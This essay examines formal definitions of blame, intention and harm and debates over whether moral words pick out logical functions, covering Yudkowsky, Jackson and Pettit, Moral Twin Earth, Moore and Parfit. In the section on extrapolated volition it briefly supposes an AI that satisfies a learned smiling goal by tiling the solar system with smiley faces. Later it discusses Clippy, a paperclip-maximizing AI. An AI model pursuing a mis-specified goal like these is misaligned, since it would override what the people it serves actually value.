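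Intention can depend on how finely the model divides events. Suppose someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it before it reaches five others. The person intends only to hit the man if the model has separate variables for the hit and his death, but intends his death if a single variable covers both. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single variable is appropriate when the person cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. The choice of variables then depends partly on the person's mind, and anyone who can imagine the hit without the death has a convenient excuse.

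Under this definition of blame, a person can intentionally cause a death and have no blame for it. In a case adapted from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones intentionally kills Smith with poison, but if he hadn't, a man named Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith. If Black's probability of success is 1, Jones has no blame for the death, because he could not have made it less likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find this reasonable and add that such certainty is unrealistic. Most people would still blame Jones. The formula measures only how much difference his action made to the probability of the death, and a full judgment of responsibility also has to consider causation and intention.

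Moral judgments enter these definitions in at least two places. A drunk driver may believe that an accident is unlikely, and a lazy doctor may not have read the warning about a drug. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge them by the probabilities they should have had. The definition of intention also requires a list of alternatives to compare with the chosen action. Suppose someone saves George instead of saving both Tom and Jim, because saving those two would ruin his new shoes. If the only alternative is doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends to save George but not to protect his shoes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add the "moral" choice of saving Tom and Jim to the list so that he counts as intending both.

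They set aside the question of determinism and assume that agents always have choices. If Yudkowsky's account of "could" is right, it would justify that assumption.

### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a common philosophical account on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

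harm = expected value of max(0, U(default outcome) − U(actual outcome))

The maximum ensures that only losses count, so a benefit to one patient can't cancel out a harm to another.

In their example, half of untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest. Half of the rest survive anyway, so 60 + 20 = 80 percent recover. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent. Half of the patients it kills would have survived untreated, assuming it kills regardless of how their disease would have developed.

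| Out of 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | 80 | 80 |
| Recover, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |

If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the expected harm is 0 for Treatment 1 and 0.1 for Treatment 2. Each treatment saves a net 30 patients, so an agent that chooses only by recovery rates has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues propose that the agent instead maximize U − λ × harm, where U is utility and λ is the extra weight given to harm. The agent would then choose Treatment 1 for any positive λ.

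Richens and colleagues found that, in a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trials, a dose below the most effective one could reduce harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the benefit. They also proved that, under fairly weak conditions, any objective based only on circumstances, actions and outcomes will favor needlessly harmful actions in some environments. Avoiding harm therefore requires a causal model. Trial results alone do not determine that model, but the researchers can calculate upper limits on the harm without knowing the model.

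### Which default, and what if someone else would have done it?

The amount of harm depends on the default. Suppose the default is Treatment 2, the standard care, and the two treatments work independently. Treatment 2 would have cured 16 of the 20 patients in 100 who die under Treatment 1. Treatment 1 therefore has an expected harm of 0.16, although it harmed nobody under the previous default.

The default also determines whether failing to help someone counts as harming them. A doctor who withholds Treatment 1 from 100 patients harms nobody if the default is no treatment, but harms the 30 it would have saved if the default is to give it. Richens and colleagues suggest choosing a default to suit the question, such as a placebo when assessing a medicine and standard practice when assessing negligence. This is sensible, but to choose this way, people must already have some idea of what they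 want "harm" to mean.

Backup causes are also a problem for the simple definition of harm. If the bottle belonged to Carol, Suzy's throw left Carol no worse off, because Billy would have broken it anyway, so the definition implies that Suzy did not harm her. Richens and colleagues observe that philosophers' puzzles about harm are often the same as their puzzles about causation, and they offer a more complicated measure that depends on the path from action to outcome.

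*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022), by Sander Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, builds directly on the definition of causation. This helps with Suzy's case, because her throw caused the loss whether or not Billy was ready. The paper also replaces the default action with a default level of utility, and an action can be harmful only if the outcome falls below that level. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Even if they are wrong, someone still has to choose the default utility.

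### What the definitions take as given

| Concept | What researchers have defined | What someone still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A process that compares the results of available actions | A rule for supposing that a known program gives a different output |
| Causing an outcome | A test that changes one event and holds others as they were | The variables and equations |
| Blame | How much more likely the action made the outcome, adjusted for cost | Reasonable beliefs, and how much costs excuse |
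| Intention | Whether the agent would still have acted if the outcome were guaranteed | The agent's beliefs and preferences, and the alternatives to compare |
| Harm | Loss of utility compared with a default | The person's utility function, and the default |

Some of these inputs may be ordinary physical facts. An agent's beliefs and preferences presumably depend on its brain or program, although nobody can yet infer a utility function from a brain. A default can also be a physical fact, if "standard care" means what most doctors actually do.

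If we measure harm against the care doctors usually give, and most doctors are negligent, then a patient who receives the usual bad treatment has not been harmed. We could avoid this result by defining standard care as what doctors ought to do, but the definition of harm would then contain a moral word, "ought". The reduction would be incomplete until someone had reduced that word too.

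## Which logical function does a moral word pick out?

Anyone who defines standard care as what doctors ought to do needs an account of "ought". Yudkowsky proposed one in *By Which It May Be Judged*, published on 10 December 2012, five days after *Mixed Reference*. He claims that a moral word stands for a logical function, as "product" does in the apple example, and that a moral judgment applies this function to a physical situation.

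### Three people and a pie

Zaire, Yancy and Xannon come across a pie in unclaimed territory at the same moment. Zaire wants the whole pie. Yancy thinks a third each is fair. Xannon thinks fairness means giving equal weight to everyone's ideas about what is fair. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. Fairness can depend on many things, such as who did the work, but nothing distinguishes the three, so fairness here means dividing the pie into equal parts. The logical function that "fair" picks out gives each of them a third, whether or not they ever divide the pie that way.

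Zaire could complain that Yudkowsky has defined "fair" to suit himself. Yudkowsky answers that mathematicians use axioms, such as the rule that two different numbers cannot have the same successor, to show which subject they are discussing. He thinks the idea of equal division shows in the same way that the subject is fairness.

He rejects Xannon's definition as circular, like saying that "fzeem" is whatever everyone thinks is fzeem. A calculation shows when this is a problem. Suppose we average the three proposals for Zaire's share, z, and count Xannon's proposal as the average itself:

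z = (1 + 1/3 + z) / 3

The solution is z = 2/3, which leaves a sixth of the pie for each of the others. Xannon's rule therefore gives a definite answer here, though it rewards Zaire for demanding everything. But if all three people adopted the rule, the equation would be z = (z + z + z)/3, which is true for any value of z. Yudkowsky is right that fairness cannot consist only of agreement, because people need something to agree about.

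In more complicated cases, he says, a disagreement about fairness could have any of three sources:

- Someone has made a slip in applying the function. Suppose there is only enough pie to keep one person alive, and a person's idea of fairness implies drawing lots. If they conclude that the three should divide the pie equally and starve, they have made something like an error in multiplication.
- Someone has the facts wrong. They may think there are two pies, or that Zaire has no experiences and so doesn't matter morally.
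- People attach different functions to the word "fair". They then have no common subject to disagree about and simply want different things.

### Could a stone tablet make killing right?

Yudkowsky's argument that rightness is logical starts from Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or it is pious because they love it. Atheists often ask believers a similar question, whether torturing babies would be good if God commanded it. Most people say no, which suggests that God's commands don't make things good.

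Yudkowsky extends this to everything physical. In his example, if someone recarved a stone tablet listing the rules of morality so that it recommended killing babies, killing babies would still be wrong. Changing any other object would not make it right either. He concludes that what is right must be a logical matter, because the mark of a logical truth is that nobody can coherently picture a world where it is false.

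This applies to moral standards, not to particular acts. Whether it is wrong to give a child peanuts depends on whether the child is allergic to them, so a judgment about a particular act is a case of mixed reference.

The argument also assumes that physics and logic are the only options. Some philosophers, often called Mooreans after G. E. Moore, believe in moral properties that nobody can describe without using moral words. They can agree that recarving a tablet changes no moral truths, and add that these truths are irreducible and the same in every possible world. The argument therefore works against someone who looks for goodness among physical objects, but a Moorean can accept all of it except the conclusion.

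### Three rules for one pie

Equal division looks inevitable in Yudkowsky's example partly because he doesn't mention how much each person would enjoy the pie. Suppose a whole pie would give Zaire 1 unit of satisfaction and Yancy or Xannon 2, with smaller pieces giving proportionally less.

| Rule | Shares for Zaire, Yancy, Xannon | Satisfaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 5/3 |
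| Equal satisfaction | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 | 3/2 |
| Greatest total | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |

(Yancy and Xannon could divide the pie between them in any way without changing the greatest total.)

Each rule treats people equally in some respect, giving them the same amount of pie, the same satisfaction, or the same weight for each unit of satisfaction. Three people who know all the facts and each apply a different rule correctly could each call a different division fair. They may attach different functions to the word "fair", or they may all have in mind a more complicated function that would settle the matter, which at least two of them have misapplied.

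Asking people about more cases may not reveal which explanation is correct, because different functions can agree on every case they have considered. For example, John Nash proposed a bargaining rule that makes the product of everyone's gains as large as possible. In the pie example, it gives each person a third, as equal division does. But the two rules give different answers if Zaire is full after a quarter of the pie. Equal division still gives Zaire a third, wasting a twelfth of the pie, while Nash's rule gives Zaire a quarter and the others three eighths each. If Yancy has never thought about people getting full, there may be no fact about which rule Yancy meant.

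### What does the referring?

Several philosophers thought Yudkowsky was treating "fair" as a rigid designator, a word that refers to the same thing in every possible world. He disagreed, because he doesn't want to rely on the word to refer at all. If somebody hears "numbers" and thinks of Euclidean geometry, they have attached the sound to a different subject without saying anything false about numbers. He wants to talk about one particular logical entity, which he could pick out with axioms or with a rough mental image, and he doesn't mind what anyone calls it. He adds that his ontology has no room for "designation" as a third thing alongside physics and logic, so anyone who relies on it has to reduce it to something else.

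He thinks feelings can refer to logical entities too. For example, an unexpectedly short proof gives him a feeling of elegance. If someone rewired his brain to produce that feeling whenever a proof contained a lot of vowels, the feeling would then be about vowels, and those proofs would not become elegant.

This answers Zaire, who cannot earn a bigger share by redefining a word. But the same problem arises for Yancy's mental image, because something has to make it an image of equal division rather than of Nash's rule. Yudkowsky says we can recover the axioms behind a rough image by asking the person questions. That works for numbers, where five axioms are enough and nearly everyone gives the same answers, but one person's answers about fairness might not fit any single rule.

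### Moral functionalism

Academic philosophers have a more systematic method for using people's opinions to work out what their words refer to. In *Moral Functionalism*, Jackson and Pettit (2023) hold that moral words get their meanings from their roles in "folk morality", the moral opinions that ordinary people share. Folk morality has three parts. Input clauses connect nonmoral descriptions with moral ones, as in "inflicting suffering is bad". Internal role clauses connect moral words with each other. Output clauses connect moral beliefs with behavior. For example, people who believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians.

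To turn these clauses into definitions, Jackson and Pettit use a technique that Frank Ramsey invented and David Lewis developed for defining the terms of scientific theories. A version with only two moral words, "fair" and "better", shows how it works:

1. Collect the platitudes. Mark van Roojen's review of an earlier paper by the pair, *van Roojen Reviews Jackson and Pettit* (1995), offers some examples. Lotteries are often fair. A fair outcome is better than an unfair one, other things being equal. People who believe an option is best prefer it, other things being equal.
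2. Join the platitudes into one long sentence, T(fair, better).
3. Replace each moral word with a variable wherever it occurs, giving T(x, y), and say that something fits: ∃x ∃y T(x, y). This is the Ramsey sentence. In this case, it means roughly "there is a property x that lotteries often have, and a relation y such that outcomes with x stand in y to outcomes without it", and so on.
4. Define each moral word by its place. A division d is fair if and only if ∃x ∃y [T(x, y) and d has x].
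5. Investigate which property actually fills the place of x. That property is fairness.

The definition in step 4 contains no moral words, so it isn't circular, even though "fair" and "better" each appear in platitudes about the other. It also explains why moral facts supervene on nonmoral ones. Nearly all philosophers agree that if two acts are alike in every nonmoral respect, one cannot be right and the other wrong. We should expect this if "right" has a definition in nonmoral terms. Mooreans also accept supervenience but have trouble explaining it.

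Jackson and Pettit's other argument comes from the way philosophers argue about utilitarianism, the theory that people should always do whatever produces the most happiness. Critics object that it would sometimes require punishing an innocent person (an objection about input clauses), that it demands too much (internal role clauses), and that nobody could live by it (output clauses). Jackson and Pettit think utilitarians would have won if they could explain away every such clash with common opinion, because there would be nothing left to prove. This is a good description of how philosophers argue, though a Moorean might say that common opinion is only evidence about moral facts and does not determine them.

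### When several things fit the role

We can apply the method to the pie using three more platitudes about fairness: people with equal claims should get equal amounts, someone who benefits less from a given amount should get more, and everyone should get some when there is enough to share. The greatest-total rule violates the third platitude, equal shares violate the second, and equal satisfaction violates the first. No rule satisfies all three in this case, so the Ramsey sentence is false if we take each platitude strictly.

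Functionalists do not take them so strictly. Elliott and Isserow explain in *Moral Kombat* (2024) that a term picks out the "best deserver" of its role, meaning whatever comes closest to filling it, if it comes close enough. Folk morality can therefore be wrong in places without making moral words empty. Jackson and Pettit compare this with the discovery that atoms can be split. People had thought atoms were indivisible, but they relaxed that requirement instead of concluding that there were no atoms.

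Functionalism alone doesn't guarantee that anything comes close enough to filling the roles of moral words. J. L. Mackie argued that nothing fills them, so ordinary moral claims are false. Jackson and Pettit answer that moral language helps people who live together settle competing claims, which would be surprising if its words picked out nothing. This is a reasonable argument that something roughly fills the roles, but it doesn't show that only one thing does. In the pie case, the best deserver depends on how much each platitude counts, and people disagree about that. Van Roojen likewise questioned whether any role has a unique occupant.

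Jackson and Pettit offer two replies. The optimistic one appeals to "mature folk morality", the theory people would converge on after removing inconsistencies and attitudes they came to regret. In support, they point out that philosophers who write books on ethics must expect to persuade somebody. This shows philosophers hope for convergence, but is weak evidence that it will happen.

Their pessimistic reply accepts that there may be several mature moralities, similar and each consistent. Moral words would then differ slightly in meaning from one person to another. Most disagreements would still be substantial, but some would be merely verbal. They consider this a real drawback but say rival theories share it, because whether two people mean the same thing by "right" is always an empirical question.

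### Can anyone prove that a division is fair?

Wei Dai, another LessWrong writer, answered Yudkowsky on 26 December 2012 with *Morality Isn't Logical*. Once a mathematician has checked a proof in a consistent system, nobody needs to worry that another proof will establish the opposite. But people constantly overturn moral arguments with other moral arguments. For all we know, Dai wrote, someone reasoning about fairness "may just be taking a random walk" between conclusions, and would have reached different ones if they had met the arguments in a different order or mood.

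The pie example shows how this could happen. Suppose someone finds two principles persuasive: that equal claims deserve equal amounts, and that a fair division leaves everyone equally satisfied. This person accepts any persuasive principle that doesn't conflict with one they already hold. They will give Zaire a third of the pie if they hear the principle about equal amounts first, and half if they hear the one about equal satisfaction first. They make no mistake of reasoning or fact in either case, and there may be no answer to which function they meant by "fair" before they heard the principles.

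Dai suspected that "morality is logic" was true only in a trivial sense. If the claim means that some algorithm describes how people think about morality, then literary criticism is logic too.

RobbBB, who had debated the scope of the thesis under *Mixed Reference*, responded by dividing Yudkowsky's view into three claims:

1. Precise definitions of words like "fair" are reasonable candidates for what those words mean.
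2. Such definitions require nothing beyond physics, logic and mathematics.
3. It is useful to go on speaking in moral terms, with these definitions in mind.

Dai could not think of an objection to the second and third claims if the first was true, but thought moral words were unusually hard to make precise. RobbBB compared today's moral thinkers with the Pythagoreans, who split into rival camps over irrational numbers because they had never defined their terms carefully. Their quarrels did not prevent later mathematicians from reasoning carefully about numbers. Dai replied that careful reasoning about morality might be possible, but that nobody knows how to do it yet. Dai suggested that it might also be impossible to reason carefully about which mathematical sets really exist.

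Yudkowsky liked RobbBB's division. He admitted that he had not given morality an effective description, and that his own moral arguments appeal to reasons he hopes other people share rather than deriving anything from axioms. But he maintained that these reasons have an effective description, as would any idealized version of them. Dai then asked for the procedure that would eventually turn moral arguments and implicit reasons into a utility function.

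Nobody in the exchange supplied an effective description. Yudkowsky had claimed only that one exists, and the lack of one so far does not refute that. Dai's objection is stronger against the idea that each moral word picks out a single function. A way of thinking that depends on the order of arguments is still an algorithm that physics and logic can describe completely, but it leads to a different function for each order.

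### Where do the axioms come from?

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci (2013) reviewed the dispute in a blog post, *LessWrong on morality and logic*. He agreed with Yudkowsky about the pie and thought Dai's idea of logic was too narrow, because logic also includes inductive and probabilistic reasoning, where nobody expects mathematical proofs. He added that people deny climate change and evolution, and their disagreement does not count against the facts. That comparison seems hasty, because scientists have methods for settling such disputes that both sides would accept in other cases, and Dai's complaint was that moral reasoning has nothing similar.

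Pigliucci mainly criticized Yudkowsky for claiming that morality is "logic all the way down." He argued that logic needs axioms, and that neither logic nor physics supplies the axiom that life matters more than paperclips. He thought this axiom came from biology, since morality makes sense only for creatures with certain needs, such as conscious social animals.

A reader suggested that Pigliucci and Yudkowsky disagreed less than Pigliucci thought, because biology explains why humans care about one logical function rather than another but doesn't make the function's results true. Pigliucci answered that Yudkowsky could not consistently say this. The reader's distinction is sound, however. Evolution explains why people count, and if our brains had evolved differently we might not count apples, but there would still be six apples on the table. Pigliucci is right, though, that if biology determines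 which function people have in mind, logic alone cannot tell us what "fair" refers to, and we have to study people.

### Moral Twin Earth

Studying people might show that different communities have different functions in mind. The philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons use this possibility to argue against theories like Jackson and Pettit's. They adapt a thought experiment by Hilary Putnam about a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its lakes, which the people there call "water", is a different substance, XYZ. If one of them says "water is not H₂O" and an Earthling says it is, both are right, and they are not really disagreeing.

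On Moral Twin Earth, people use "good" and "right" much as we do, to guide decisions and criticize one another, but they apply the words differently. *A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* describes a version in which Earthlings' use of "good" depends on what maximizes happiness, while Twin Earthlings apply it to options they could will as a universal law. An Earthling says it is right to kill one innocent person to save five, and a Twin Earthling says it isn't. If each community's folk morality determines what "right" means there, both statements could be true, as in the case of water. But most people feel that the two speakers really disagree. Horgan and Timmons conclude that "right" must mean the same on both planets, so its meaning can't depend on local folk morality.

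The case is hard to make precise. The more similar the two moralities are, the more likely it is that one property best fills the role in both. If the moralities are very different, the sense of disagreement fades. Elliott and Isserow imagine people who call an action "right" only if it involves vigorous exercise, and we would conclude that these people were talking about fitness.

But suppose the case does work, and the two communities' words pick out different properties. Elliott and Isserow argue that people can disagree without contradicting each other. In one of their examples, a match will start when it next rains. Kano sees storm clouds to the east and says the match will begin soon. Sonya replies that the wind is blowing from the west. Both sentences could be true, yet Sonya clearly disagrees with Kano about when the match will start. Similarly, if Sonya calls giving to charity "obligatory"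 and Kano, from another world, denies it, they probably disagree about whether there are especially weighty reasons to give. This reply works only if they share the idea of a weighty reason, and a critic could construct another Twin Earth around that idea.

The conflict over the pie has a simpler explanation. Suppose "fair" means equal satisfaction on Earth and equal shares on Twin Earth. An Earthling and a Twin Earthling could learn this and accept that both had spoken truly, but they would still have only one pie to divide. The Earthling would want Zaire to have half, and the Twin Earthling would want Zaire to have a third. This is Yudkowsky's third source of disagreement, people wanting different things. It explains the conflict, but not the feeling that at least one of them must be mistaken.

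Other philosophers try to preserve that feeling by looking for a more general role that both moralities fill, such as meeting human needs. *The Revenge of Moral Twin Earth* (2023) illustrates this with diets. People in the Americas once met their nutritional needs with potatoes, corn and game, and people in Southeast Asia with rice, fish and greens. If "right" refers to whatever meets human needs, the two communities are talking about the same thing. But the paper points out that two moral codes might meet human needs equally well, as two diets can. The communities would then go on disagreeing about particular acts even if they knew everything relevant.

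These examples are consistent with the claim that moral words can be expressed in physics and logic, since every candidate is an ordinary function or property. But the differences between the candidates matter a great deal to anyone who has to choose one as a utility function.

### Specifying the function indirectly

Writing the function down directly is risky because even a small misunderstanding could have enormous consequences. Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and acquires a goal it could satisfy by filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. Understanding today's values better would not remove the danger. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the hypothetical example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligence to promote their virtues, including glorious death in battle.

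The alternative is to describe a process that would lead to the right function. Suppose a friend asks for orange juice, and you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if they knew what you know. Yudkowsky calls this extrapolating someone's volition. He would do it by giving a mind more knowledge, more arguments to consider and a better understanding of itself. Someone who wants revenge, for example, might give up the idea after a long talk about what revenge does to societies.

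As a theory of what "right" means, this has two stages. Let M be your mind as it actually is now, and let E be the process of extrapolation, which takes a mind and returns a function that evaluates situations:

R = E(M)

A situation s is right to the degree R(s). Nobody can compute R(s), so people remain uncertain about what is right, just as they can be uncertain about how many grains of sand are on a beach.

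If "right" meant whatever you would want after extrapolation, in any circumstances, then taking a pill that made you want to murder people would make murder right. Arbital avoids this by fixing M as your actual mind. After taking the pill, you would have a different mind, M′, and would act on E(M′). But "right", as you use it now, refers to E(M), which the pill does not change. In the same way, a pill that made you miscount apples would not change the number of apples.

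Arbital lists Jackson's moral functionalism among the closest antecedents of Yudkowsky's theory, and the two have a similar structure. Jackson and Pettit look to the moral theory that a community would reach after reflection, while Yudkowsky looks to what one person would conclude. Both can explain how people can be mistaken about morality and later correct themselves.

Extrapolated volition also has Dai's problem. If the order of arguments affects what a person ends up believing, E must specify an order, or a way to combine the results of different orders, and each choice may give a different R. E must also exclude things that change people's minds without being good arguments, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. Arbital proposes deciding what to exclude by standards that we would endorse ourselves, but people may disagree about those standards too. And giving someone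 "more self-control" requires deciding which parts of a person should control the others. These are choices about how to construct a counterfactual, like the choice of what to hold fixed when we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot, except that here they could change what counts as right.

Even with E settled, R depends on whose mind it starts from. One reader of *By Which It May Be Judged* worried that human intuitions might differ too much for humanity to have a single coherent volition. Another thought that most people give similar weights to the important things, and someone asked how that reader knew. No one has the evidence to settle this. If Zaire and Yancy would still want different divisions after learning everything relevant and hearing every good argument, then "fair" picks out one function for Zaire and another for Yancy, and they will have to bargain over the pie.

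## Does a physical and logical description leave out what we ought to do?

Suppose people managed to write down the function behind "right". A computer could then take a full description of a situation and score every available action. It might give 8 to donating a kidney and 3 to buying a yacht. Many philosophers think this would still leave something out, because the scores would not include the claim that we ought to do whatever scores highest. If that claim is a further fact, and neither physics nor logic supplies it, then it is a third kind of fact and the thesis is false.

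### Moore's open question

The classic argument comes from "The Subject-Matter of Ethics", the first chapter of G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). It applies to any proposed definition of "good", such as "pleasant". If that definition were correct, asking whether pleasure is good would only be asking whether pleasure is pleasant. Moore thought anyone who considers the two questions can tell that they are different. By contrast, nobody who understands the words can seriously ask, "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?"

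Moore also considered a more complicated definition, that good things are the things we desire to desire. If A is one of them, we can still ask, "Is it good to desire to desire A?" Under this definition, the question means "Do we desire to desire to desire to desire A?", and Moore observed that nobody has anything so complicated in mind when asking it. He concluded that "good" stands for something simple that has no definition.

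Someone who accepts one of these definitions could reply that the question isn't really open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* therefore restates the argument with the weaker premise that such questions at least seem open to people who understand moral words. The simplest explanation is that they are open.

But a question can seem open for other reasons. People follow rules of grammar that they wouldn't recognize in a textbook, so they may wonder whether a sentence that breaks one of those rules is really ungrammatical. Jackson and Pettit's theory allows the same for moral words, since people can respect the platitudes about fairness without recognizing the definition that best fits them. Similarly, someone who hasn't done the multiplication can wonder whether 97 × 103 is 9,991, although logic alone settles the answer. If "right" stands for a very complicated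 logical function, we should expect questions about it to seem open too.

### Water and H₂O

Moore's argument is much better evidence about meanings than about properties. Before chemists discovered what water is made of, someone who understood both terms could have asked, "This is H₂O, but is it water?" The question was open even though water is H₂O, because the two terms differ in meaning while referring to the same thing. "Pleasant" and "good" might likewise differ in meaning and still refer to one property.

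The comparison with water does not show that goodness is a natural property. "Water" refers to H₂O because of causal links between speakers and the liquid in lakes, and Moral Twin Earth casts doubt on whether such links could determine what moral words refer to. A Moorean can also say that "water" meant something like "whatever this liquid is", which left chemists to discover what the liquid was, and that the meaning of "good" leaves no similar discovery to make. Jackson and Pettit would disagree, since they think moral words mean whatever best fills a certain role.

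### Why a correct reduction might still feel wrong

In *By Which It May Be Judged*, Yudkowsky accepts that the question would feel open even if someone found the right function. To explain why, he returns to the feeling of elegance a short proof gives him. This feeling could be about something precise, even if the person who has it can't say what.

One precise measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given string of symbols. A string that repeats "01" half a million times has low complexity, because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will print it. The exact figure depends on the programming language, and no program can calculate it for every string. But a drug that made every string feel simple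 would not change any string's complexity, so a feeling of simplicity can be mistaken. Yudkowsky admits that his sense of elegance also depends on what surprises him, and therefore on his education.

He thinks the feeling of rightness is similarly about things like life, happiness, friendship and freedom, though we don't experience it as a formula. Reading the whole formula would not produce the feeling, just as a written description of the brain activity involved in seeing blue doesn't look blue. A person could therefore see that an event scores highly by the formula and still wonder whether it is really right.

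If this is correct, the feeling of openness is very weak evidence that goodness is irreducible. Suppose we start with equal chances that goodness is irreducible and that it reduces to something. Suppose also that the question would certainly feel open if goodness were irreducible, and would have a 95 percent chance of feeling open if it were not. Finding that the question feels open should then raise the probability that goodness is irreducible from 50 percent to about 51 percent. Yudkowsky has no experiment to support his psychological claim, but it is plausible, since most cyclists would not recognize the equations that describe how they keep their balance.

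### The paperclip maximizer

If rightness is only a function that human brains happen to compute, other minds might compute something else. Yudkowsky's example is Clippy, an imaginary AI that cares only about the number of paperclips. Our function, R, ranks saving a life above making a thousand paperclips, and Clippy's function ranks them the other way round. Yudkowsky says it is simply true that saving the life is better, because "better" refers to R. Clippy isn't mistaken about this, since it isn't trying to do what is right and has no more need to calculate R than a pocket calculator does.

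Someone might ask whether we are justified in following R, or whether Clippy's following C is arbitrary. Yudkowsky answers that "justified" and "arbitrary" also stand for functions that belong with R, and that by these functions we are justified and Clippy is arbitrary. Clippy has a different standard, which Yudkowsky calls "clippyflurph". Saving lives has no clippyflurph, but that doesn't make it unjustified, because clippyflurph and justification are different properties.

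Clippy could understand all of this perfectly and carry on. Many philosophers want to add that Clippy is wrong about what it has reason to do. McPherson (2015) observes in *Open question argument* that the most influential modern defenses of Moore concern the role moral concepts play in deciding what to do.

### Parfit's case for irreducible facts

The moral philosopher Derek Parfit held that natural facts are different in kind from normative facts, which are facts about what we ought to do, what we have reason to do and what matters. For example, observation can show the natural fact that a medicine will relieve someone's pain. Parfit thought the fact that this is a reason to give them the medicine was too different to be that natural fact or any other. He wrote in *Responses* (2017) that if there were no irreducibly normative facts, nothing would matter, because we would have no reason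 to care about anything.

Parfit compared these facts to the truths of logic and mathematics, which people don't discover by observation. He thought mathematical truths don't require numbers to exist anywhere, and that normative truths likewise don't require strange objects. Like Yudkowsky, he denied that anyone could find moral standards by searching the physical world. But Yudkowsky thinks these standards follow from the function a speaker has in mind, while Parfit thought no description in non-normative words could capture the claim that we should act on that function. If Parfit is right, normative truths are a third kind of fact, distinct from physical and logical ones.

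His triviality objection is meant to show that reductions fail. *Cancelling Schroeder's Implicature* (2015) gives the example of a philosopher who makes two claims:

- You have a reason to do something just when it would fulfill one of your desires.
- Having a reason to do something consists in its being something that would fulfill one of your desires.

Parfit concludes that a reduction turns serious moral claims into trivial ones. For example, the claim that we have reasons only to fulfill our desires seems important, and people argue about it. But if having a reason consists in fulfilling a desire, there is only one property, and the claim means only that acts with this property have it.

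According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Parfit thinks a claim's triviality depends on which properties it ascribes, not on the concepts it uses. So it isn't enough to answer that "reason" and "desire" differ in meaning. Schroeder writes in *What Matters about Meta-ethics?* that Parfit counts a claim as "positive" only if it implies that things with some natural property also have a different, normative property.

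### How naturalists reply

That definition seems to assume what Parfit needs to prove. Naturalists, who believe that moral facts are natural facts, never claimed that there was a second property. The discovery that water is H₂O was a major one, even though it didn't reveal a second substance. Parfit accepts that "water is water" and "water is H₂O" state the same fact in one sense and different facts in another.

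His defenders can argue that the discovery that water is H₂O was informative because it connected being H₂O with other properties, such as filling lakes and quenching thirst. A moral discovery must likewise connect a natural property with something else, which may be irreducibly normative. Jackson and Pettit can answer that the natural property turns out to fill the role that folk morality gives to rightness. Their method describes this role without moral words, so the discovery does not require anything irreducibly normative.

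Frank Jackson also has a more general argument, based on supervenience:

1. Describe every possible right act in complete nonmoral detail, giving a list of descriptions D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on.
2. Acts that are alike in every nonmoral respect are alike morally. So in every possible world, an act is right if and only if it fits one of these descriptions.
3. If two properties belong to exactly the same things in every possible world, they are the same property.
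4. Rightness is therefore the property of fitting D₁ or D₂ or D₃ and so on.

Parfit would reject step 3. He points out that only the number 2 could be an even prime or the positive square root of 4, yet being an even prime is not the same property as being the positive square root of 4. Even if Jackson is right about properties, his list may be infinite, and an infinite list that no rule generates is not the effective description Yudkowsky wants.

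Peter Railton, another naturalist, distinguishes reductions that vindicate something from reductions that eliminate it. People still believed in water after learning that it was H₂O, but they stopped believing in "polywater", a supposed new form of water that chemists studied in the 1960s, when it turned out to be water with impurities. Railton wants to vindicate value. He says, roughly, that what is good for you is what you would want for yourself if you were fully informed. In one of his examples, a sick traveler craves milk because he doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Clear liquids would be better for him, and if he drinks them and recovers, he may start to prefer them. The fact that they were good for him then helps explain why his preferences changed.

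Mark Schroeder puts a similar condition on any reduction. He is more confident that some things matter than that mattering reduces to anything, and he would abandon a reduction that implied nothing matters. Parfit had written that if normative truths were reducible, he and some of the philosophers he admired would have wasted much of their lives. Schroeder answers that Parfit made a great contribution to ethics, that such contributions matter, and that a good reduction would leave both claims true. This seems right, since explaining what something consists of is different from showing that it doesn't exist. But Schroeder's answer doesn't show that anyone has found such a reduction.

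### Does deliberation need irreducible truths?

David Enoch bases his argument for irreducible normative truths on how people make decisions. Scientists believe in electrons because their best explanations require them. Enoch argues that we can no more give up deliberating than we can give up explaining, so we are equally entitled to believe in whatever deliberation requires. Someone deciding whether to leave a job is trying to find the right answer, unlike someone picking one of two identical cans from a shelf. Trying to find the right answer makes sense only if there is one, and Enoch thinks that only irreducible normative truths could provide it.

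The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises two doubts about Enoch's argument from deliberation. Needing a belief does not make it true, and it is unclear why the truths we need for deliberation have to be irreducible. The second doubt seems especially serious. A planning program that ranks outcomes by R also has an answer to find, because R may already rank leaving the job above staying before the program works this out. Enoch therefore relies heavily on his separate objections to naturalism.

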